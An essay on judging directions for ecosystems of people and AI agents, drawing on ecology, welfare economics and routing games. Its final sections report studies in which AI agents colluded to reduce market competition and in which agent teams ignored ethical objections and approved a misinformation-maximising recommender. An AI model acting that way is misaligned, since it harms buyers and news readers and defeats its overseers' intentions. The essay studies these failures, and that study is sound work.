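# What counts as a good direction for an ecosystem of people and machines

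## Ecosystems of people and machines, and what it means to guide one

An ecosystem of people and machines is a set of people, organisations and AI agents whose results depend on one another's actions and which no single party controls. An AI agent is software that chooses actions toward a goal, usually on someone's behalf. For example, it books an appointment or picks a route, where an older program would have shown its user a list. Shoppers, online marketplaces and shopping agents make up one such ecosystem, and drivers, navigation services and the road authority make up another. Many people hope to steer these ecosystems in a good direction, but it is not obvious what a good direction is when the participants disagree about what is good. Most of the tools for answering this question come from moral philosophy, social choice theory (the study of how to turn many people's rankings into one)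 and welfare economics (the study of how to judge economic arrangements by how people fare under them), and nearly all of them are older than AI agents.

### Parts and features

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of such an ecosystem. Each AI agent acts automatically on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation accountable for the agent's actions. These pairs of agents and principals belong to an organisation, such as a clinic or a marketplace, which specifies norms. A norm is a shared rule or expectation about conduct, backed by approval or sanction. Participants can break a norm and try to justify doing so, but they cannot override a technical restriction, such as a booking system that refuses a second appointment.

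In law and economics, an "agent" is someone who acts for a principal, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the theory of that relationship to software. It gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must report back, or whether it may delegate part of the job to other agents, so problems can arise between a single user and agent. Most questions about ecosystems would remain even if every agent did exactly what its principal meant, because they concern interactions among many such pairs.

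In an ecosystem, what one participant gets depends on what the others do. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, each for a different user. One gives way in exchange for a payment, which it spends on a request that matters more to its own user. Nobody could have predicted either user's result by inspecting only one assistant. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) similarly argues that evaluating an AI as a single entity can overlook interactions that matter for an organisation's performance and welfare.

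These ecosystems also have feedback, in which the effects of an action become conditions for later actions. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) traces this loop in recommender systems, where users' choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices train the next version. One of the studies it reviews simulated predictive policing. Officers went each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, discovered crime there partly because they were there, and filed reports that fed the next prediction. In the long run, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembled the historical record. To correct this, the researchers made a small change so that the system became less likely to send officers back to a district as discoveries from it entered the data. The simulation used simple urn models, so it shows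 that the loop can distort a picture of crime, but not how often this happens in real police forces.

Finally, no single party controls the ecosystem. Different users and organisations run the agents, so, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, perhaps no party can see the state of the whole. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) likewise places control in the coordinated activity of people, AI agents and organisations, not in any one of them. A platform that writes the rules has far more influence than any user, but it cannot determine the result, because the result also depends on how everyone else responds to those rules.

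Two cases near the boundary help show what counts as an ecosystem. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner agent, an executor agent and a reviewer agent that write code together. These agents have different jobs but no objectives of their own, and whoever runs them directs them all to one goal, so they are closer to a single tool than to an ecosystem. The paper also doesn't count agents as a society if they roam the open internet with no shared protocol and no way to settle disputes. "Ecosystem" is a looser word and can include them, since they still interfere with one another and people may want to change their lack of shared norms.

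### Guiding without commanding

In *Dancing With Systems*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows (2020) argued that people cannot control complex systems but can design and redesign them. She saw a small example of the difference in her own office at Dartmouth College, which replaced the thermostats in individual rooms with a central computer. The main effect she noticed was that temperatures swung more widely, because corrections came hours or days late and often overshot. This is one occupant's observation, but the mechanism is general. A central controller needs prompt information about an outcome to command it, and often lacks that information.

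Guiding an ecosystem means changing the conditions under which its participants act. One way is to change the rules: Lee and colleagues suggest that if the agents of well-resourced users keep monopolising appointment slots, the platform can cap each agent's allocation or set up a priority queue. Another is to change incentives. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same sum of a virtual currency and letting their agents bid for shared resources, so that prices rise where demand is strongest.

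Changing what information is available is sometimes enough to guide an ecosystem. Meadows recounts that a 1986 US law required companies to report each plant's chemical emissions. The first figures came out in July 1988, local newspapers printed lists of the worst polluters, and within two years reported emissions had fallen by 40 percent without fines or lawsuits. She concedes that the companies reported these figures themselves. There is also no comparison with what would have happened without the publicity, so the case suggests that publicity can have a strong effect but doesn't measure that effect.

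The remaining option is to change the agents. Developers can retrain them, and principals can instruct them differently. Ajmeri and colleagues propose agents that notice when no available action satisfies both a principal's values and the organisation's norms. These agents would then prompt a reconsideration of the values, asking the principal where necessary. The proposal is a research agenda, and no one has built such a system. Changing the agents is the most contentious form of guidance because it may change people as well as software.

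Participants will adapt to whatever a guide changes. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes how firms split an AI system into modules, or rearrange how they make decisions, to stay below a regulatory threshold. He concludes that a regulator should ask how an intervention will reshape the behaviour of the whole system, as well as how risky a given product is. His evidence comes from student dropout in engineering degrees, and he extends it to AI because both are systems of adaptive participants. That analogy seems reasonable as a warning. Kolt adds that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to keep a human agent in line, may work badly on software that acts at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret. A guide may do better to aim incentives at the principals the software acts for, because they can be fined.

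### A town with three directions

An invented town makes these ideas easier to test. It has 100 residents, and each has an AI agent that competes with the others for clinic appointments and road space. The town must choose one of three directions. Under A, the agents bid freely. Under B, a residents' assembly allocates both by rule. Under C, the town caps the agents' activity. The residents fall into three groups, and everyone in a group fares the same.

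| Group | Residents | Welfare under A (free bidding) | Welfare under B (assembly) | Welfare under C (cap) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 6 | 4 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 35 | 2 | 9 | 5 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 25 | 7 | 3 | 8 | C, A, B |

Each figure is the welfare of one resident, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The figures cover the whole period under a direction, not just its last day. Reading along a row gives that group's ranking. Comparing rows also requires an interpersonal comparison, such as a judgement that one person gains more than another loses. If the town moved from A to B, for example, each member of group 2 would gain 7 and each member of group 1 would lose 4. Some economists and philosophers doubt that anyone can have good grounds for judging that the gain is bigger than the loss.

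The last column shows preferences, which are rankings of one option over another with no reasons attached. A value is something a person thinks is worth caring about and can give reasons for. Two members of group 2 might both prefer B, one because she expects shorter waits and the other because he thinks neighbours should settle such things together. If the waits under B turned out to be long, probably only he would still prefer it. The example assumes that residents prefer whatever is better for them, but real people often don't.

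*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which a shared goal hides different preferences. After an earthquake, AI agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics firm must work together to deliver medical aid. The charity prefers to prioritize by need, each government prefers to put its own citizens first, and the firm prefers the cheapest route that meets its contracts. An agent that reports only the shared goal leaves out most of what the parties will argue about.

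An externality is an effect of a choice on someone who had no part in making it. If an agent provisionally holds three appointments for a resident who needs one, the people waiting for the other two bear an externality. Now suppose that every agent checks for cancellations every second. An agent that checked once an hour would lose slots to the rest, so no resident gains by having it slow down alone. That is an equilibrium: a state in which no participant gains by changing its own action alone. The word carries no praise, since everyone in the town might prefer that all the agents slowed down. (The "value-norm equilibrium" of Ajmeri and colleagues is a different notion, a condition in which members' values and the organisation's norms agree.)

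A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. For example, two residents make one when they swap appointments because each prefers the other's time, provided that nobody else minds. No move between the town's three directions is a Pareto improvement, because every such move leaves at least one group worse off. Where the parties' aims conflict, Carichon and colleagues recommend Pareto-optimal solutions, which are those that leave no Pareto improvement to make, and add that clear measures are then needed for choosing among the trade-offs. The town's choice depends entirely on those measures, because none of its three directions is a Pareto improvement on another.

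### Four questions in one word

"Is A a good direction?" can mean "Is A good for a particular member?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* notes that we usually take "good for" a person to be about that person's welfare. A resident of group 1 who calls A good for her and a resident of group 2 who calls it bad for him are both right, and they don't yet disagree because each is talking about their own welfare.

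The question can also be about the ecosystem as a whole. Meadows lists creativity, stability, diversity, resilience and sustainability as properties to aim for at that level. A town whose clinic bookings recover within an hour of a computer failure is more resilient than one where they take a week. This question is easily confused with whether something is good of its kind, as in "a good knife". Philosophers, following Peter Geach, call this the attributive use of "good". In that sense, a stable, resilient cartel is a good cartel, even though its customers may wish it would collapse.

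Judging whether A is good all things considered means counting everything of value, including effects on people who only drive through the town. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes things that are good for someone from things that are good from everyone's point of view. Philosophers dispute whether the second kind can exist without the first. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* sets out three options: having value for its own sake might always consist in benefiting someone, it might always consist in being good without reference to any beneficiary, or there might be both kinds of value. Suppose a new road would cross an old meadow. Someone who thinks the meadow is valuable whether or not anybody ever enjoys it cannot judge the road overall by its effects on welfare alone, even if she knows all of them.

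Even if we settled how good a direction is, we would still not know what anyone may do. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) separates the theory of value, which covers which states of affairs are good, from the theory of the right, which covers which actions are right. A mayor who rigged the vote to get the best direction might bring about a good state of affairs by acting wrongly.

Whether A is just is a question about what people can claim from one another and on what grounds. Tomašev and colleagues use a test from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. After an auction, no user should prefer another user's bundle of resources and leftover currency to their own. Everyone in Dworkin's auction starts with an equal budget, so whether free bidding in the town is just depends partly on how residents got the money their agents bid, which welfare figures don't record. Tomašev and colleagues admit that even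 equal budgets may not be enough, because a more capable agent can bid more shrewdly with the same sum. They also discuss the "price of fairness", the gap between the most welfare attainable and the welfare that a fair distribution yields. If the gap is above zero, a town cannot have both the fair distribution and the largest total welfare. The size of the gap depends on the notion of fairness used.

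### States and courses of change

Any of these questions can be about a system's state or about how it is changing. Suppose two towns each have an average clinic wait of ten days. A year ago, the wait was twenty days in the first town and five in the second. A survey today would find them equal, even though waits have been getting shorter in the first and longer in the second. Meadows wanted analysts to ask how a system reached its present state and where it will end up if nothing changes, as well as what is wrong with it now. She also warned that people misjudge trends. For example, they will swear that rainfall is decreasing when the records show that it has become more variable, with deeper droughts and greater floods.

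A direction is the way an ecosystem is changing, judged over the whole course and not only at the end. A destination is a described end state that a direction is supposed to reach. Two courses can share a destination and differ a good deal in value. One town might cut its wait for a doctor to five days by hiring more doctors, while another might choose a course that gets there only after three years in which a third of its residents can hardly see a doctor.

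Courses also differ in what they rule out. Paz describes how early technical choices, and the data that the first firms accumulate, become hard to reverse. If the town let agents bid for five years, some residents would have paid for better agents and some firms would live off selling them, so a cap would be harder to impose than it is today. The standards for judging a course may also change. Carichon and colleagues argue that values and preferences are partly a product of the interactions they are supposed to govern, so aligning many agents with people cannot mean hitting a fixed target. Their position paper does not measure how large this effect is. But if they are right, a town that picks B because of what its residents care about now may find that ten years of assemblies have changed what they care about.

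## Whether an ecosystem has a good of its own

Meadows lists properties to aim for in a whole system, such as stability and resilience, but the list doesn't settle why anyone should aim for them. Perhaps they matter only because people tend to live better in a stable, resilient town. Or perhaps the town itself can fare well or badly, apart from how its residents fare. In that case the table of three directions is missing a row for the town, because it gives welfare figures only for three groups of residents. Ecologists and environmental philosophers were the first to argue about this, over natural ecosystems such as forests, lakes and prairies, which include both living things and their physical surroundings.

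### The land ethic and ecosystem health

In *The Land Ethic*, the American forester Aldo Leopold (1949) extended the moral community to soils, waters, plants and animals. He held that an act is right if it helps to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong if it does the opposite. He asked for respect for this community as such, as well as for its members, so he seems to have thought that the whole matters in itself. Much of his evidence supports only the weaker claim that farmers' self-interest does not protect soil well. In 1937 Wisconsin offered farmers free technical help if their counties would write their own rules for land use. A decade later no county had written one, and farmers had adopted only the practices that were profitable for them. This is compatible with the view that soil matters only because later farmers will need it.

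Leopold defined the health of land as its capacity for self-renewal. Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, restates a fuller definition he and his colleagues published in 1992, under which a system is healthy if it is active, maintains its organisation and autonomy over time, and is resilient to stress. Vigour is the system's activity or productivity, such as plant growth in a lake or the gross national product of an economy. Organisation is the number and diversity of interactions among the system's parts. Resilience is the system's ability to keep its structure and pattern of behaviour under stress. Costanza measures it as the most stress the system can take without shifting to a new state, divided by the time it needs to recover. He multiplies the three into an index of health, H = V × O × R, where O and R run from 0 to 1.

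Costanza intends the index to fall during eutrophication, when excess nutrients feed an algal bloom. He expects the loss of organisation and resilience to outweigh the rise in vigour, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose fertiliser runoff triples a lake's vigour from 10 to 30 and cuts its organisation and resilience from 0.8 to 0.5 each. The index rises from 6.4 to 7.5, so the lake scores as healthier after the runoff. That result depends on how somebody chose to scale the three quantities.

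The older standard was to return a natural ecosystem to its condition before people disturbed it. Costanza rejects this standard, partly because the first inhabitants of Australia may have turned closed woodland into open woodland, which they burned almost every year. The open woodland then lasted 10,000 years. He doubts that anyone can decide purely objectively which woodland is the undisturbed state, and concludes that social goals must help decide. He also agrees with critics that "health" is a normative concept, but considers this an advantage. However, if people's goals help determine what counts as healthy, people can't use health as an independent guide to which goals to have, and the woodland's health is weak evidence that it has a good of its own.

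### Goals and by-products

A more basic objection, which Costanza discusses, is that ecosystems aren't organisms and so can't have health at all. He replies that both are complex living systems and share many properties. In 1988 the philosopher Harley Cahen argued that they don't share the property that matters. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A thing can have interests only if it has goals. A plant that grows toward the light has a goal even if it feels nothing, so it is at least a candidate.
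2. A by-product of what a system's parts do is not a goal of the system.
3. The stability of a natural ecosystem could be a goal only if natural selection had favoured whole communities for being stable.
4. According to mainstream ecology and evolutionary theory, selection doesn't work on whole communities in this way.
5. So this stability is a by-product, and natural ecosystems have no interests.

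A footpath across a field illustrates the second premise. The farmer ploughs it up every spring, and by summer it is back in the same place. No one is trying to maintain it, since each walker just wants the shortest way to the station. The path's return is dependable and useful, but the plough doesn't harm the path. Holmes Rolston, who defended duties to ecosystems, describes the picture of nature behind the fourth premise, in which young pines smother one another, black walnuts poison their neighbours, and any harmony is superficial.

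Most of the replies concern the third premise. McShane (2014), in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*, traces arguments of this type to a theory on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection preserved it. Hearts exist because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function. Natural ecosystems don't reproduce, so the arguments conclude that they can't acquire functions this way. McShane objects that biologists now distinguish several roles in selection. Only genes copy themselves in the relevant sense, while organisms, groups and perhaps ecosystems can interact directly with the selective environment. None of the roles includes organisms but excludes ecosystems.

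McShane also argues that past selection is a poor guide to present interests. As the climate changes, behaviour that helped an animal's ancestors may kill it. The theory also implausibly gives interests to an evolved organism but not to an exact copy built in a laboratory. It would likewise deny a town or a marketplace a good of its own, regardless of how it works, because neither has the right evolutionary history. McShane claims only to have removed an obstacle to the view that ecosystems have welfare, not to have shown that they do.

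Many philosophers of ecology already reject selection-based functions for ecosystems, as *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function* notes. Some of them prefer organisational accounts, on which a part's function is its contribution to maintaining a system that maintains the part. For example, rainforest trees release water that falls again as rain and sustains them. If this is enough for a function, then a function doesn't require a history of selection, and the forest's persistence is more than a side effect, since its parts help to produce it and depend on it.

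This reply works only if the system has reasonably clear boundaries. But *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* describes evidence that species come together through historical accident and don't come and go as units. Odenbaugh (2019), in *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, argues that organisational accounts face serious problems when applied to ecosystems. He defends a "systemic capacity" account, in which a part's function is roughly its contribution to something the whole can do. This account may be all ecologists need, but it doesn't support the idea that ecosystems have interests, because it would also give algae the function of keeping a polluted lake murky.

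Even a complete organisational account would leave a gap between function and welfare. A candle flame helps maintain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but few people think blowing it out harms the flame. Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, presents the gap as a dilemma. If an ecosystem's "flourishing" means that it functions well, the word only redescribes its performance. If it means that things are going well for the ecosystem, someone must explain how a system with no unified subject can be better or worse off.

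One response is that people are collectives too. *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable* points to the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on each person, and concludes that ethics will have to be exclusively about ecological collectives. The biology shows that a collective can have welfare. But a person who contains thousands of species of bacteria still has a point of view from which pain is bad, and there is no sign that a lake has one. I therefore think Cahen's conclusion holds up better than his third premise.

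### Whether the whole may outrank its members

Even if a biotic community had a good of its own, it would be unclear how much this good should count against the good of its members. Jamieson (1997) quotes a 1980 essay in which J. Baird Callicott, the land ethic's leading philosophical defender, located "ultimate value in the biotic community" and measured the value of individuals by that standard. In 1983 Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, objected that this permits sacrificing individuals for the whole, and called it environmental fascism. If a rare wildflower contributes more to the community's integrity, stability and beauty than a person does, the land ethic seems to permit killing the person to save the flower.

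Callicott answered that the land ethic adds to older duties rather than replacing them, which fits Leopold's description of ethics as growing by successive additions. He grounds the land ethic in the kind of moral sentiments that David Hume and Adam Smith described, which people have toward several communities at once, including their families, their countries and the land. He later proposed two rules for conflicts: duties to closer and longer-standing communities come first, but duties that protect stronger interests can override duties that protect weaker ones. The first rule puts the person before the flower, and the second can put an ancient forest before loggers' jobs.

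The answer deals with Regan's case, but it gives up the 1980 claim that individuals' value depends on their place in the whole. It also requires someone to judge how strong a forest's interest is. Newman imagines a strict rainforest reserve whose managers, for the forest's own sake, now forbid hunting and clearing by an Indigenous community that has lived there for generations. If the community's interests always take priority, the forest's separate value makes little difference. If they don't, the forest's defenders must specify which of those interests give way and why. A mayor who makes 40 residents worse off "for the good of the town" owes them a similar explanation, which she will find easier to give if she can name the people who gain.

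### Firms, markets and towns

Organised groups of people may have a better claim than forests to goals of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent represents how things are, represents how it wants them to be, and can act on the first to bring about the second. A group can meet these conditions if its members are organised so that the group forms judgements and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them.

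List and Pettit deny that a group's attitudes are simply the majority attitudes of its members, because of cases like the following. A firm's three directors agree that it should buy a warehouse if, and only if, demand will grow and loans will be cheap. The first director believes both, the second believes only that demand will grow, and the third believes only that loans will be cheap. Each condition therefore has majority support, but only the first director thinks the firm should buy. If majorities settled every question, the firm would accept both conditions and still vote against buying. It can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the conditions and acting on the result, but then it buys the warehouse even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't.

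A market has no such procedure. When bread is cheaper in one town than in the next, traders carry it to the more expensive town for their own profit until the prices meet. The common price is a by-product of their trades, like the footpath, and not a deliberate correction of an inconsistency. Under direction A, where agents bid freely, the invented town resembles a market. Under B, an assembly that remembered its past decisions and kept to them might make the town a group agent, at least for clinic appointments and road space. Most ecosystems of people and machines are closer to the market, since no single party controls them and no common procedure forms their goals.

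But being an agent doesn't show that a group has welfare. Under Cahen's first premise, goals are necessary for interests but not sufficient. Suppose owners set up a company that will clean an old mine and then dissolve. Once we know how its dissolution affected the workers, owners and neighbours, it would be odd to ask whether it was good or bad for the company. List and Pettit themselves hold that something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings.

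Some goods need a group. No one can sing four-part harmony alone, and a choir's sound isn't the sum of four solos. But it is the singers and listeners who enjoy the harmony, so it is a good for members, even though only the group can provide it.

### Resilience, stability, growth and diversity

Resilience helps bad states last as well as good ones, so its value depends on the state it preserves. In a shallow lake, algae can block the light until the rooted plants die. Without roots to hold the mud, the wind keeps stirring it up, and the water may stay murky for years after farmers cut the runoff that started the process. This murky state is resilient in Costanza's sense because it withstands much stress without shifting to another state. The encyclopedia article *Ecosystem health* similarly describes algae-dominated coral reefs as a highly resilient state that people may find very undesirable.

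The same is true of stability. Imagine a caste society that has lasted for centuries. Birth fixes each person's work, hundreds of occupations depend on one another, harvests are good, and the old order re-forms after every famine. Costanza means his definition to cover economic systems as well as lakes, and this society would probably score well on all three of his measures, even though the people at the bottom lead short and humiliating lives. A defender of the index could reply that caste wastes talent and makes a society more brittle than it looks. That may be true of some caste societies, but the objection to caste should still apply to a durable one. The defender could instead say that the society is doing well and its lowest members badly, but then it is hard to see what "doing well" means beyond that the society keeps going. Stability is valuable as a means, because people can plan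 around rules that won't change overnight.

Growth is at best a means, and it is a poor guide when nobody checks what is growing. Leopold observed that pioneers who cleared land released its stored fertility, and that the resulting burst of plant and animal life hid the damage. In the town, hiring another doctor is growth that patients can use, but if every agent starts checking for cancellations every second, the booking system becomes far more active without creating any extra appointments.

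Diversity is often useful as insurance. A town with three booking systems can carry on when one fails, and Leopold thought that vanishing species might prove necessary in ways nobody suspected. But more diversity isn't always better. Fifty incompatible booking systems would be a nuisance, and more kinds of fraud would be no improvement. People also can't assume that diversity brings stability, a hypothesis that Callicott acknowledges became a "theoretical pariah" in ecology a quarter of a century after Leopold's death.

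Of the four, I think only diversity could plausibly be an end in itself. Someone might believe that a region with five living languages is better than a region with one, even if everybody would be equally happy in either, without thinking that the region itself is better off. McShane describes this view, on which a state of an ecosystem can be good without being good for the ecosystem, and notes that its defenders must explain why diversity is good where it benefits no one and how much welfare people should give up for it. A town that spent its clinic budget on preserving a dialect would need an answer to the second question, even if every resident agreed that the dialect was valuable in itself.

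## Why agents that serve their users well can do badly together

If a town has no welfare apart from that of its residents, there seems to be an easy way to make it go well: give every resident a good agent. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Each AI agent serves its principal faithfully, which means that it takes whichever action is best for its principal given what everyone else is doing.
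2. Each principal knows what is good for them and has told the agent.
3. So each agent does what is best for its principal.
4. So the ecosystem goes well.

Both premises are doubtful. People misjudge their own interests, and some of what they care about isn't passed on between users, firms and markets. But even if both premises were true and everyone had an agent, the argument's last step wouldn't follow. An agent that does its best "given what everyone else is doing" takes the other agents' actions as fixed. Another combination of actions might be better for every principal, but no agent can bring it about alone.

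The simplest cases are social dilemmas, in which each participant does better by making a certain choice, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all of them make it than if none do. Suppose two residents each have an agent that can hold either one clinic slot or three. If both agents hold one, each resident's welfare is 8. If only one agent holds three, its resident gets 9 and the other resident gets 3. If both hold three, the clinic wastes hours on slots that nobody uses, and each resident gets 5. Whatever the other agent does, holding three is better for an agent's own resident (9 rather than 8, or 5 rather than 3). Two faithful agents will therefore both hold three, and each resident will get 5 instead of 8.

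### Pigou's two roads

According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to notice, in 1920, that drivers who each pick their own quickest road can waste time overall. In the modern version of his example, two roads lead from a town to a station. One always takes 1 hour. The other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do. Suppose drivers care only about arriving soon, and each has a navigation agent that picks the quickest road for that driver.

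The second road is quicker as long as anyone is still on the first, so the agents keep moving drivers onto it until, in equilibrium, everyone takes it and every trip takes 1 hour. If a share x of the drivers took the second road and the rest took the first, the average trip would take (1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x² hours. This average is smallest when half the drivers take each road, at 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes.

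*Resource Augmentation* (2020) defines the price of anarchy as the cost of an equilibrium flow divided by the cost of an optimal flow, which here is 1 ÷ 0.75 = 4/3. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in a 1999 paper, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019).

The even split is also a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium. Drivers on the first road still take an hour, and drivers on the second now take half an hour. But the split is unstable, because an agent could save its driver almost half an hour by switching him from the first road to the second.

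The waste comes from an externality. With 100 drivers, each extra driver on the second road adds 36 seconds to every trip on it. If 80 drivers are already there, an agent that switches its user to that road does exactly what he wanted and saves him about 11 minutes, but the other 80 drivers lose 36 seconds each, or 48 minutes in total.

In 1968, Dietrich Braess published a more surprising example, in which a new option makes everyone worse off. Two routes lead from home to work. Each has one road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. The fixed-time road comes first on one route and second on the other. Drivers split evenly, and each trip takes an hour and a half. The town then builds a link between the midpoints of the routes, so short that it takes no time to cross. Drivers can now use both x-hour roads and avoid the fixed-time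 ones. In equilibrium they all do, and each trip takes two hours. No driver would gain by returning to an old route alone, since that would also take two hours.

How much time drivers waste depends on how travel times rise with traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* reports a proof that the price of anarchy can't exceed 4/3 if each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. It also cites an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore. But the price of anarchy can be much higher on roads that stay clear until they are nearly full and then jam. If Pigou's second road took x¹⁰ hours, everyone would still use it in equilibrium and take an hour, but the best split would cut the average trip to about 17 minutes. The price of anarchy would then be about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

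The price of anarchy also depends on what we want from the roads as a whole. The 4/3 figure compares average trips. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) discusses comparing the longest trips instead. By that measure, no other split of drivers improves on Pigou's equilibrium, because somebody always takes an hour. On other networks, this measure has no upper limit even when travel times rise linearly with traffic. The navigation agents' performance is the same under both measures, so we can't use it to choose between them.

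A town can remove the waste without changing the agents. A toll on the second road that drivers value at half an hour would make the roads equally attractive when traffic splits evenly. However, each driver would still bear the equivalent of a full hour, so drivers gain only if the town spends the revenue on something they want. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) considers the cruder remedy of slowing roads down. Suppose traffic lights add a long delay to the second road whenever more than half of the drivers use it. Agents will then stop sending drivers there once half have taken it, so the delay never occurs. The paper proves that slowing roads in this way can eliminate the waste in Pigou's network and cut the worst case for two parallel roads with straight-line travel times from 4/3 to about 1.19.

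### What prices can do

A defender of the original argument can reply that Pigou's road is free, and that people usually waste things that are free. Where people pay for what they use, economists have a theorem that comes close to vindicating the argument. Under the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put in its modern form in 1951, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that it leaves no Pareto improvement to make. The theorem has conditions:

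- Everything that people care about has a price, so there are no externalities outside the market.
- No buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices.
- Everyone knows what they are buying.
- Each person would always prefer a little more of something.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose people have traded until nobody wants to trade further at the going prices, and that some redistribution of the same goods would be better for Ann and worse for no one. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her old one, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have bought it and spent the change on something extra. So the new bundles cost more in total than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so no such redistribution is possible.

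This result is strong because the agents make every trade that would benefit everyone involved, even though each considers only its own principal and the prices. AI agents could bring real markets closer to the theorem's conditions, because they can compare thousands of offers and read the small print.

They could also push markets further from those conditions. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents in markets divided up the goods among themselves or reduced competition without being told to. It attributes this collusion to agents successfully pursuing the goals their principals gave them. A seller's agent that learns to keep prices high is serving the seller well. But the theorem no longer applies, because the sellers are influencing prices, and buyers pay more than they would in a competitive market.

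Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only efficiency. If one resident owned everything in the town and wanted to keep it all, that would be Pareto efficient, since any gift to the others would leave her with less. Efficiency also isn't enough to choose among the town's three directions. Under the second welfare theorem, which requires stronger conditions, a market can reach any efficient result if someone first redistributes what people own. But someone still has to decide which result to aim for, and that takes a view about fairness between winners and losers, which an agent doesn't supply by serving one resident faithfully.

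### Competition for a single user

Competition might also help when the first premise, that agents are faithful, fails. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can do well by consulting several AIs when none of them is aligned with her interests. In their example, a doctor consults AI models that each favour effective treatments but also favour their own sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company sponsors a model, the biases cancel out, and the average of the models' aims matches the doctor's.

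A utility here is a number from 0 to 1 for how good someone considers an outcome. The general condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' utilities, plus a constant, stays within a small distance ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. The user must also get the same result whichever AI helps her fully, which holds, for example, if a perfectly aligned AI could teach her the best action. Under these conditions, the user's expected utility in any equilibrium among the AI providers is at most 2ε below what she would get from a perfectly aligned AI.

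In the proof, one provider switches to behaving as a perfectly aligned AI would, and the user then does at least as well as she would with such an AI alone. Because the providers are in equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. The outcome is the same whichever one switches, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. That average tracks the user's utility to within ε, so she can't gain more than 2ε from the switch. This means that before the switch she was already doing almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

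The condition seems plausible in some markets. Collina and colleagues compared AI and human answers to opinion polls and found that, on a wide range of questions, a mixture of several models' answers could match a person's opinions better than any single model's answers did. However, mixing doesn't remove a bias that all the models share. If every drug company prefers that doctors prescribe some drug rather than none, no mixture of their models will give due weight to rest and exercise.

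The guarantee also covers just one user, who does about as well as she would with a faithful agent. This supports the first premise of the original argument but doesn't fix the flaw in its last step. Every driver in Pigou's example already has a perfectly faithful navigation agent. If several navigation services competed for each driver, the winner would still recommend the second road.

### Experiments on groups of AI agents

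Drivers on Pigou's roads affect one another only by taking up space. AI agents can also divide up work and persuade or copy one another, so groups of them can go wrong in other ways. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites three 2026 experiments as evidence that alignment (roughly, the match between an AI's behaviour and human intentions or values) may not carry over from individual agents to groups.

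*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents running on the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical conduct. In ten of these, the AI acted as a consultancy writing a proposal for a client, in a situation modelled on a case brought by a US federal agency. One client was a regional bank that wanted a larger market share and higher profits, goals that Countrywide Financial had allegedly pursued through discriminatory lending. In the teams, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated a discussion among them. An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed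 the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals scored about 0.55 higher on business value than the single agents' proposals and about 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22 percent of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals.

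The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed to a proposal without considering its ethics. Second, when other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. Something similar happened in one of the two software tasks. A team built a news recommender, and fake articles tended to attract more views. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

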